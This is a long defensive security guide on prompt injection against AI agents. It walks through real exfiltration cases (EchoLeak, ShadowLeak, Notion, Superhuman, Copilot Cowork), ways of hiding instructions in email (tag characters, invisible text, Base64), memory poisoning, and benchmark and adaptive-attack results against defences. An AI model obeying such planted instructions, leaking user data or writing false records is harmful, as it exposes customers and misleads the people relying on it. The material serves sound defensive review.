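In EchoLeak, the employee's own browser made the first request, so a browser policy could in principle have stopped it, and the employer's network equipment might have recorded it. In ShadowLeak, the request went directly from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, bypassing the employer's web gateway, device monitoring and browser settings. The user had nothing to notice either, because the leak did not depend on displaying anything. ChatGPT restricted the addresses from which it would show images, but Radware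 observed no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. An organisation can decide whether to connect its mail to an agent that browses the web from the provider's servers, but once it does, it depends on the provider to block or record the agent's requests.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. A Radware spokesperson said that the company had not seen anyone exploit it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. This is less reassuring than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Radware's researchers had described such leaks as nearly impossible for a business customer to detect, and an outside security company would have had little chance of seeing one. OpenAI was better placed to check, but in the statement that The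 Record quotes, it did not say whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Search tools that open pages

The workplace application Notion added autonomous agents in September 2025. Their web search tool could send data out because it accepted web addresses as well as search terms, as Willison explains in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*. A reviewer might miss this by classing search as an input, since its purpose is to bring information in. Abi Raghuram of the company CodeIntegrity hid instructions in a PDF and had the agent summarise it. The agent read a list of clients, joined the company names and revenue figures into one string, and gave the search tool an address on Raghuram's server that contained the string.

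An ordinary search term is a poorer way to leak data because it goes to the search company, not the attacker. Search terms from the shop's assistant stay on the shop's own servers, as long as the search tool does not also open web addresses.

Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting web addresses. Notion responded by improving its detection of injected instructions and requiring the user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious or model-generated link, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). It also let administrators turn off web access. CodeIntegrity's attack was a demonstration, and neither account reports a real theft.

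In January 2026 PromptArmor found another way for data to leave Notion. According to the summary in hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a planted document made the agent add an image to a page it was updating and put the page's text in the image address. By the time Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside address, it had already saved the edit and the browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked even if the user answered no.

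A page-opening tool can leak data even when the model isn't allowed to compose addresses. Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited the linked addresses in 2026. Paul built a website whose pages offered links for the letters of the alphabet, and which told visiting AI assistants to find the user's profile by following these links one letter at a time. Claude composed no addresses, but the order of its requests to Paul's server revealed the user's name. Paul also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

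### Shared storage

An agent can leak data through shared storage by writing it somewhere the attacker can already look, without contacting the attacker's server. For example, if an agent adds notes to a calendar entry, a guest from another company can read them. The shop's tickets are also shared storage.

An agent can also expose data without moving it, by changing who can see it. Rehberger cites a ChatGPT plugin called Chat with Code, which had permission to change settings on GitHub. Instructions on a web page made ChatGPT use the plugin to turn private code repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin. A reviewer who looked only for tools that transmit data would have missed this risk.

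Some attacks combine an automatic request with a service that stores data. In January 2026 Willison described a flaw in the email application Superhuman, where a planted email caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from the Google domain that hosts these forms, and a form saves data that arrives in an image request. The browser contacted only Google, and the attacker collected the data from the form later. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Allow lists can fail like this whenever a permitted service stores or forwards data for anyone.

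### A message to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork, which works across a user's Microsoft 365 account, normally asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a Teams message. It makes an exception for messages to the user, but these messages could load outside images, and PromptArmor exploited the exception in a test in May 2026. The exception otherwise looks reasonable, since a message to oneself stays inside the company and tells its reader nothing they could not already find.

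PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack in which the victim uploaded a *skill*, a file of reusable instructions for the agent, that they had found online. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. When the victim asked for a review of the week's work, the agent fetched download links for recent files and put them into image addresses in a Teams message to the victim. The links were pre-authenticated, so anyone who had them could download the files without logging in. When the victim opened the message, loading the images sent the links to the attacker's server, and the attacker could then download the files. Although an image address can hold only a little text, a pre-authenticated link inside it can expose a document of any length.

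PromptArmor ran only five trials, and the attack succeeded in all of them. The attack also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable model PromptArmor tried, which searched more thoroughly than the default setting and leaked more documents. The agent's activity log never showed the content of the malicious message. Users can also schedule such a review to run regularly, and then nobody is watching when the agent writes the message. PromptArmor published the attack to warn users of a risk in the product's design, but describes only its own tests and reports no criminal use of the method.

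The shop could create the same channel by accident. Suppose the assistant can write staff-only notes on a ticket, and the ticket software emails each new note to the employee responsible. If the employee's mail program loads outside images, a stranger can receive whatever the assistant put in an image address in the note.

### A checklist for outbound channels

A reviewer can work through these questions for each place where the agent's output goes.

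1. Does the screen that shows the agent's answers load images from outside servers or display clickable links? Check the web, mobile and desktop versions separately.
2. Where else does the output appear later? Include notes, notifications, calendar entries and messages to the user, and check whether each of these loads images.
3. Do people use the agent through a chat application that previews links?
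4. Can any tool open a web address, even one described as a search tool? If so, find out whether the model can compose the address or choose among links on a page that an attacker wrote.
5. Who outside the organisation can read each record or file the agent writes? Check too whether the agent can change sharing settings or create download links.
6. Do filters and approval prompts act before the request goes out? A prompt that appears after the browser has loaded the image is too late.
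7. Does any permitted outside service forward requests or store data for other people?
8. Who would have a record of a leak through each channel, and could the organisation obtain it?
9. Does a harmless test confirm the answers? Have the agent output an image and a link that point to a server the reviewer controls, with an invented customer's name in each address, and do not click anything. If the name appears in the server's log, the channel is open.

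## Checking for harm that needs no leak: false summaries and altered records

The shop could close every outbound channel by blocking outside images on the employee's screen, preventing tools from opening web addresses, and keeping customers from seeing what the assistant writes on tickets. A stranger who emails the shop could then no longer receive its data, but could still influence what the assistant tells the employee and writes in the shop's records.

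A false summary or altered record can be worth more to an attacker than stolen data. A summary that describes a fraudulent invoice as legitimate may persuade an employee to pay it. Changed bank details redirect the next genuine payment, and a complaint wrongly marked "resolved" may hide a fraud for weeks. If another program relies on a value the assistant wrote, a false value can trigger an action that the assistant has no tool to perform.

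### How a summary comes to vouch for a fraud

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a two-sentence instruction to summarise it. Two invoice emails looked almost identical on screen, but one contained an extra 472 characters in white, zero-size type. These made up nearly half of the text the model received.

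Gibney fixed the criteria before running each email ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and a false invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. They also left out the real contact's name and the real deadline, which every summary of the clean email included. None mentioned the hidden text, so a reader had no sign that anything was wrong.

The add-in had none of the usual safeguards, and Gibney ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. The ten runs are therefore closer to one repeated result than to ten independent trials. They show that an unprotected summariser can fail completely, but they don't measure the failure rate of commercial products.

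Commercial products have failed in similar ways, though. In July 2025, researchers at 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI, made Google's Gemini add a false security warning and a fake support number to an email summary (IT Brew, 2025). *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Permiso later got convincing security alerts into summaries by Microsoft Copilot. The results differed between Outlook's summarise button, the Copilot pane and Teams, so a reviewer should test every place where staff can ask for a summary.

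Permiso calls the underlying problem *trust transfer*, in which users treat the assistant's output as coming from the system even when an attacker has shaped it. Employees learn to look for an odd sender's address, a strange link or clumsy wording in a stranger's email. A summary removes these clues because the model restates the stranger's claim in its usual prose, and the employer's software displays it beside true statements from other messages. Employees may also have asked for the summary to avoid opening the emails.

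Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. *Black Hat 2026* by eSecurity Planet describes a demonstration in which an attacker took over an employee's mail account and told Copilot to create a rule that moved sign-in alerts to Deleted Items. The attacker already controlled the account, so this was not prompt injection. But an agent that files email or closes tickets can also put a warning where nobody will look, and an attacker could request this through a planted instruction.

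### What security companies found in real mail in 2026

*Threat Spotlight* (2025), by the email security company Barracuda, reported malicious prompts hidden inside harmless-looking emails. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign in which the same message targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the sample looked like internal correspondence. It was sent from and to the same mailbox, and its public-sector domain helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation.

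The email included a password-protected attachment, which many security scanners cannot open, along with the password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. Even if the recipient ignored the email, the hidden instructions could make an assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

The company found four common ways of hiding such instructions:

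- HTML comments, which are notes in a message's code that mail programs don't display;
- text that the message's styling makes invisible, for example by colouring it white;
- Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits;
- zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the AI to include an urgent task in its summary to change a supplier's payment details. The AI needs no payment tool for this fraud because the employee makes the change.

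On 22 October another email security company, Sublime Security, observed invoice fraud emails that contained invisible instructions for AI agents. It published its report four days later, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) recounts the findings. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company. They included a forged conversation, invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company, and a 10% discount that would soon expire.

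The attackers hid the instruction by putting it in a white, one-pixel HTML element with no height or width and writing it in Unicode *tag characters*. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, includes an invisible tag character for each ordinary letter, digit and punctuation mark. Mail programs don't display these characters, but software can convert them back into readable text, and some models can read them directly.

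The hidden instruction was for an agent to forward the email and invoice, unchanged, to what appears to be an accounts-payable address at the target's own company. It included no request for data. Accounts payable would then have received the invoice from the financial controller, whose requests it is used to handling. The shop's assistant can't forward email, so it could not have carried out this instruction, but it could add a note to a ticket saying that the invoice was genuine.

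Sublime tried the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in a summary, and others recognised the attack and recommended reporting the email. These emails are evidence that criminals now write for AI readers, but neither Mascellino's account nor Trent's describes an agent in a real company obeying the text or a payment being made as a result.

### What the hidden text is usually for

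Most planted instructions in real email may have targeted AI security filters instead. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attacks on these filters made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing. Such a filter reads email and returns a verdict, so it can do harm without any dangerous tool. If it wrongly marks a phishing email as safe, the email reaches the inbox.

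The phishing email they analysed contained text disguised as data about the user's browser tabs. Part of the text was in the first person, as if an AI model were describing its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues also found this style effective in their experiments. Other attackers state the verdict they want, as in a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told the model to classify it as benign (SC Media, *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*). Some give no instructions and paste in a harmless newsletter to make the whole message look ordinary. Sublime Security says this works only sometimes, when the borrowed text is rich enough and the other signs of fraud are weak.

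Counts of emails with invisible text can also overstate the number of attacks on AI. Microsoft (2026) built a detector for invisible tag characters to find hidden AI instructions. On 9 February 2026 the daily count jumped from about 21,000 emails to more than 1.3 million, and later peaked at 2.37 million. The sample Microsoft examined contained no instructions for an AI. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them.

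Invoice fraud also happens on a large scale without hidden instructions. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign of more than a million emails, with a fake chief executive, a forged conversation and demands for nearly $50,000. The October campaign that Sublime reported used a similar story and added an instruction for the agent. Adding it takes almost no effort, so attackers may keep doing so even if agents rarely obey.

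### A refund that nobody approved

A false value in a record can do damage without persuading anyone. Suppose each of the shop's tickets has a refund field, which can be "requested", "approved" or "refused". Every night a payments program pays the refunds marked "approved". When the program was installed, years before the assistant, only supervisors could set that value. The assistant's permission to update tickets now lets it set the value too, so the program would pay any refund the assistant wrongly marked "approved".

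1. On Monday a customer orders headphones for €240. In the delivery note, the customer writes that the shop has already agreed to refund this order and that the ticket should show it.
2. On Thursday, with the headphones delivered, the customer opens a ticket asking about the refund.
3. An employee asks the assistant to bring the day's tickets up to date. It looks up the order, reads the note and marks the refund as approved.
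4. That night the payments program finds the approved refund and pays €240.

No private data left the shop, and the assistant used only the tools its task required. The error came at step 3, where a refund recorded as a customer's claim in the delivery note became the shop's decision in the refund field. The payments program could not distinguish the two.

A reviewer can find such cases by listing, in another column of the map of the system, the programs and people that act on each field the agent can write. The entry for the refund field would then show a path to the shop's bank account, even though the assistant has no payment tool.

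### Instructions that stay behind

The planted text can also take effect in sessions after the one in which the agent first reads it. Many agents have a *memory*, a store of notes that the software adds to the context of later conversations. If an attacker can get a false statement or an instruction into that store, it will affect sessions in which the agent never opens the original email. This is called memory poisoning.

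Greshake and colleagues showed the effect in a mock application in 2023, and Rehberger demonstrated it on Google's Gemini in February 2025. In Rehberger's demonstration, the user uploaded a document and asked for a summary. The document contained hidden instructions for Gemini to save false facts about the user once the user typed a common word such as "yes" in a later message. The delay mattered because Gemini resisted using its memory tool while processing an untrusted document. When the user's reply triggered the instructions, Gemini saved the false facts, including that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat.

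Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. The attack required the user to open a malicious document and then reply, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something, so an attentive user could have deleted the entry. Researchers have continued to study memory poisoning, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

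The shop's tickets can act as such a store. Once the assistant has written "customer is entitled to refunds without return" on a ticket, deleting the original delivery note leaves that false statement in place. A clean-up has to cover everything the assistant wrote after reading the planted text, including its summaries and notes.

### Removing text that people cannot see

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* acknowledges that no complete technical fix exists. Some easy checks still stop particular attacks, and the simplest is to give the model only the text that a person would see. Gibney recommends extracting this text before sending it to the model, which removes HTML comments, white text and zero-size type. Microsoft's email filter can instead take a picture of the message and read the words from it.

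Invisible characters need a separate step. Microsoft advises deleting one kind, tag characters, before any filter or model reads the text. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales legitimately contain tag characters, and they set off false alarms in the first version of Microsoft's detector. The shop can still delete all tag characters from the model's copy, since losing a flag there does no harm. It needs to make an exception for these flags only if it also treats tag characters as a warning sign. Zero-width characters require more care, because Persian and some other languages use them in ordinary writing.

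Stripping hidden text would have defeated Gibney's test email and removed the instruction from Sublime's October campaign. It would not have removed the delivery note in the refund example, which any employee could read. The planted text that Scholten and Filar analysed might also have survived, because it was in small grey type below a long blank space. A person would be unlikely to scroll that far, but software would still classify the text as visible. Base64 can also survive if the encoded string is displayed as what looks like gibberish.

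### Showing where each claim came from

A summary can name the source and sender for each claim. "The refund is approved" then becomes "the refund is approved, according to a delivery note typed by the customer", which gives the employee reading it a reason to check. The software should add these references from its own record of what it retrieved, because a model may leave them out, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

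Software can determine which messages the model received, but not which one led to a given sentence. It can partly make up for this by checking that every amount, date and account number in a summary appears in the visible text of the cited message. This check would have caught the €46,200 in Gibney's test. It can't detect a deadline left out of the summary, and it would accept a false figure that the attacker had put in the visible text.

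The sender's name can also give false reassurance. Barracuda's sample appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox, and email from a hijacked account has a genuine address. Source references make no difference to the payments program, because it reads only the refund field.

### Confirming payment changes by another route

Trent recommends requiring human controls and a call-back for payments and changes to bank details. In a call-back, an employee who receives new bank details phones the supplier to check that they are correct. Even if the email, the summary and the forged conversation all agree, the supplier can say the change is false. Australia's cyber security centre says fraudsters often target small businesses because they approve payments based on trust and email, without independent verification, according to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading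 your inbox*.

The phone number used for confirmation must come from a record that neither the email's sender nor the agent could have changed. In the Gemini demonstration, the summary contained a number for the victim to call. An employee who called such a number for confirmation would reach the attacker. If an agent can edit supplier records, the number on file may also be false.

In the refund example, the equivalent check would have the payments program look for a supervisor's approval in a place where only supervisors can write. That would stop the €240 payment regardless of what the assistant had read, but supervisors would have to decide every refund themselves, as they did before the shop installed the assistant. Calls and second approvals also take time, so a business will probably reserve them for money and account details, which would leave a misfiled complaint unchecked.

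### Recording who wrote each value and keeping the old one

An ordinary database update replaces the old value, and nobody can tell afterwards what it was. A *reversible write* adds the new value to a history and keeps the earlier one. For the headphones, the history might read:

| When | Change | Written by | What the writer had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10:12 | Refund: empty → requested | Customer, through the website | Not recorded |
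| Thursday 14:02 | Refund: requested → approved | Assistant, at an employee's request | The ticket and the order, including the customer's delivery note |
| Friday 01:00 | Payment: none → €240 | Payments program | The refund field |

The second row is useful only if the history records the assistant under its own name. If the assistant works through the employee's account and the database records only that account, the history will show that the employee approved the refund. When the history names the assistant, the payments program can reject any approval that the assistant wrote, which is a deterministic control. Labels that follow untrusted data from field to field could apply the same rule more widely.

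Once the shop discovers the planted note, it can use the last column to find every change the assistant made after reading the note and restore the earlier values. The search will also return unrelated changes, since an assistant that read forty tickets in one session may have been influenced by any of them. Restoring an old value can also erase a correction someone made later, so an employee has to review the list.

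A change history doesn't prevent the false write, and it helps only after someone notices the problem. By then other systems may have copied the value, or an employee may have promised the customer the money. Restoring the refund field on Friday morning would not recover the €240. The shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it, but this helps only if someone checks the assistant's changes within that day.

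## Deciding how far to trust the model to refuse

The model would not have approved the €240 refund if it had treated the customer's delivery note as only a claim. Developers work hard to train models to do this, and the newest ones refuse most planted instructions. A reviewer has to decide how much the shop's security can depend on those refusals.

### Defences that rely on judgement

Developers can fine-tune a model on examples in which outside text contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign, a published defence, does this and also gives untrusted text a separate channel in the model's input. Other defences change only the prompt. *Spotlighting* marks untrusted text with delimiters, while *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it.

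A *detector* is a separate classifier that checks either the content coming into the model or the actions the model is about to take. The one that let the EchoLeak email through checked incoming content. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both kinds in its auto mode (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Probes scan tool results for planted instructions and add a warning to the context when they find something suspicious. A classifier then checks each action against what the user asked for and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

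A check on actions might well stop the shop's assistant from copying one customer's address into another's ticket. The refund is harder to catch, because the employee's request covered changing the field, and only someone who knew what the shop had agreed could tell that the value was wrong. OpenAI says filters on incoming text have a similar problem, because recognising a well-written attack is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs. OpenAI's example, a 2025 attack email about personnel matters, worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request.

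### Attackers who adjust to the defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of known attacks and count the successes. AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Alhindi used, includes such a set. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran 105 of its attacks against four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. None succeeded, even with the researchers' own security rules switched off. When they forced parts of the agent to obey the planted text, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded.

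Real attackers aren't limited to a published list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero, with attacks adapted to each one. In the automated attacks, software repeatedly generated wordings, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers used plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how little computing power it would take.

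Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two to stop users from extracting harmful content. These are the results for eight of the ten:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success when the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters set trusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The prompt repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
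| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | A second run with a harmless task exposes planted instructions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rates against spotlighting, sandwiching and MetaSecAlign had been as low as 1% or 2%.

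Attackers can adapt to a defence once they know how it works, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the agent normally and records its tool calls, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent repeats one of the calls, the tool results must have prompted it, so MELON raises an alarm. Once the attacking software had a description of this method, it soon began to write instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising, so they took effect only in the normal run.

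These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's own test procedure where it could. In the attacks on detectors, the software also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger emailing the shop would not. The stranger can still read the assistant's update to their ticket and send a reworded email for free. If the shop uses a publicly available detector, they can practise on their own copy first.

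Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, but combining several did not solve the problem.

People remain better than software at finding attacks that work. The same team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with many people, but a shop with a public email address is also exposed to many people. LLMail-Inject, another public contest, was closer to the shop's situation because entrants wrote emails to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it act against its user's wishes.

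### The same leak in different words

An attacker may need to adjust an attack only slightly to get past a model's refusal. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a fake secret token and a rule that the token could go only to one trusted server. They asked it to summarise a web page that an attacker had written. The agent took a single step, in which it could either send data to an address or finish with a message. An attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean page and leaked it when it read the poisoned one.

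GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack in all 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then tried to get the same token leaked with less open requests. Some pages presented the token as a checksum to append or a configuration value to fill in, while others gave the attacker's server a name similar to the trusted server's. Across eight pages, including the original version, GPT-4o leaked the token in 64 of 160 trials, including every trial on two of the pages.

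The exact wording mattered a lot. Five paraphrases of the checksum page had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new pretext was much harder, and all thirteen new ones failed in 130 trials. Attackers therefore gain most from copying and varying a page that has already been shown to work.

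Some of the defences in the study were fragile. Deleting the confidentiality rule raised the leak rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference within the study's normal variation, so the rule had almost no effect. A stricter rule, which listed forbidden actions and banned passing on the token "in any form", reduced the rate to zero in 120 trials. Removing the catch-all phrase but keeping the list raised the rate to 48.8%. SecAlign, running on a small Llama model, blocked all 20 attempts at a simple attack of the kind it was trained on, but leaked the token in 32.5% of the reworded trials.

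A separate detector did better. GPT-4o-mini, asked only to look for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones. Rahman and Kim call this an upper bound because they had told the detector what to look for, and they did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

The models in this study are old or small, and its single-step test doesn't closely resemble a working agent. When Rahman and Kim tried several of their pages on the ChatGPT product, the attacks failed in all 48 valid trials, although the GPT-4o model had leaked the token up to 100% of the time on some of the same pages. They could not tell which of OpenAI's safeguards was responsible. The leak rates therefore can't be applied to current products, but the study shows that a model can leak nothing on a list of obvious attacks and still fail when one is paraphrased.

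### Scores in recent system cards

Developers publish prompt injection results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in 129 test scenarios, no attack succeeded against browser agents using Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

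TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6. When an automated attacker typed its instructions directly to the Sol version, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time. When the instructions were in emails, web pages, files or other tool results, the rate was 3.77%, roughly 75 times as high. The rates for these indirect attacks on the other two versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. A buyer who sees only the figure for direct attacks will badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that reads email.

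Older scores show how quickly results have changed and how much they depend on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, while rates for competitors such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran as high as 92%. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. The coding score was no evidence that the model was safe in a graphical interface, and it would have been weak evidence that the model was safe reading email.

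Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the summer. The shop should look up the system card for the exact model it will run, and check again when the supplier changes the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to injection tests.

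### No successes in 720 attempts

The most favourable recent result comes from Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned to test coding agents in July 2026. It prepared 72 attack scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex coding agent, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded with automatic review switched on, and 137 (19.03%) succeeded with full access and no review.

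The models themselves seem to account for most of the result that Anthropic presents as evidence for auto mode. With auto mode's checks turned off, the latest Claude models had an average failure rate of only 0.09%. If that figure covers the same three models, it means two attacks succeeded in 2,160 attempts, leaving almost none for the checks to stop.

Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a separate, harder test of the classifier using synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic points out that the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak spots, so 7% is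 not the miss rate to expect in ordinary use.

The Trajectory Labs test differs from the shop's situation in three ways. It covered Claude Code and Codex, including some tasks in a web browser, but not a support assistant working through a mailbox. The attacks were not adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense, because Trajectory Labs optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged on the newer ones. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing, so a complaint wrongly marked "resolved" would probably not have counted.

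### What the numbers allow

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attacks will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who sends a hundred different emails.

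The same formula shows how much a perfect score can establish. No successes in *n* trials does not mean that *p* is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would still turn up one time in twenty, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer depends on what counts as a trial:

| What counts as an independent trial | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts at that rate |
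|---|---|---|
| Each of the 720 attempts | 0.4% | 34% |
| Each of the 72 scenarios | 4% | 98% |

The true rate may be far below either bound. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. In the older results for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some targets were probably easy to break while others resisted however often the attacker tried. The cautious approach to the Trajectory Labs result is therefore to treat it as 72 trials, which gives a bound near 4%.

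Both bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its figures, Johann Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that was unlike those in the test. Willison (2026) explains in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the attack led the agent to unpack a downloaded archive and run ordinary-looking code, which then loaded a malicious file from the archive. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three of five and four of five. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but enough to show that the rate for this kind of attack is higher than 0.4%. The shop's assistant can't run code, so this method would not work on it, but attackers may still find a method for mailboxes that no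 existing test includes.

### Enough for everyday use, or never enough

Anthropic justifies making auto mode the default by comparing it with what users do otherwise. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in Anthropic's experiment human reviewers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode's classifier did. Many users had already turned the prompts off or written rules so broad that the prompts rarely appeared. An imperfect classifier makes these users safer if the realistic alternative is an inattentive person or no check at all. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and does not claim that auto mode removes the risk.

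Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action, but he objects to relying on it against deliberate attacks. Halving the rate of accidents halves the damage, but an attacker looks for the cases that get through and repeats them. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he wrote in 2025. After Anthropic published its results, he said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious software package if running it was part of a project's own instructions.

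The two sides disagree less about the measurements than about what kind of attacker to expect. Anthropic's argument fits settings where an occasional failure can be treated like any other error. One example is a developer working on their own project with sources they mostly chose, where few strangers can get text to the agent and backups can undo most mistakes. Another is an assistant that summarises mail for an employee, when nothing in the summary can leave the company and the employee checks anything important against the original.

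Willison's argument applies to systems that anyone can write to and that hold something worth stealing. An attacker can retry for free, and wording that works on one company's assistant may work on those of every other company using the same model. The shop's assistant is such a system whenever it can both look up customers and write on tickets.

OpenAI takes a position between the two. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model has been trained to refuse, but it designs the surrounding system assuming that some will succeed. It compares the model to a human customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise dishonest customers but expects some to get through, so it uses software to limit how much the worker can refund to any one customer.

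For the shop, this means choosing the most resistant model it can afford and adding a detector if the false alarms are tolerable, but not relying on either to keep customer data safe. The damage from each successful attack matters as much as the success rate. At a rate of 0.4%, a thousand malicious emails would produce about four successful attacks. Those four would expose at most four customers if the assistant can see only the record of the customer whose ticket is open, but the first could expose all 10,000 if the assistant can search the whole database.

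## Narrowing what the agent can read and write

Ordinary database and mail software can enforce permissions regardless of what the model outputs. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis showed the danger of granting an agent too many permissions, using a support desk much like the shop's.

### The Supabase ticket

General Analysis based its scenario on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for app developers. Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describes the set-up. Customers and support staff work under *row-level security*, database rules that decide which rows each user or role may read or change. Customers can read only their own tickets, and support staff can read only those assigned to them or their team. Neither group can read the `integration_tokens` table, which stores the keys that connect the business to other services.

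The developers have wider access. They use an assistant in Cursor, an AI code editor, and connect it to the database through Supabase's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools and data. The assistant logs in as `service_role`, a role exempt from row-level security. The attack then takes five steps:

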